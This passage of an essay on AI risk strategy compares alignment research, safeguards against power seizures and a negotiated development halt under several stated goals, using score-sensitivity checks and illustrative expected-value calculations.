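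Many of the rankings would change if the scores were slightly different. But alignment research ranks above safeguards against seizures of power under Carlsmith's goal and below them under Nielsen's, even if every score is off by one point. Alignment research leads by 3 to 0 under Carlsmith's goal and trails by −1 to 2 under Nielsen's. Moving every score one point to narrow the gap would change these to 2 to 1 and 0 to 1. Someone who rejects Nielsen's claim that alignment research is already well supplied could change its score by more than one point, and the reversal might then disappear.

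A negotiated halt is the only project that helps under all four goals, which somewhat supports the defence of vagueness. But the scores don't account for how likely each project is to succeed. Suppose someone wants to end the acute risk period and gives alignment research a 40% chance of success and a halt 10%. The expected scores are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for alignment research and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for a halt, so alignment research ranks first. If the chances change to 10% for alignment research and 20% for a halt, the scores become 0.2 and 0.6, and the halt ranks first. These numbers are invented, but MIRI described this kind of change in 2024.

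Supporters of a halt would also disagree about when to end it. Carlsmith's goal would allow development to resume once people could safely get superintelligent AI to help them. Nielsen's view would also require governance and defences strong enough to cope with what other people might do with it. Forethought's goal might require a further delay while people worked out what kind of future they wanted. The coalition could stay together while campaigning for a treaty, then split over when the treaty should expire.
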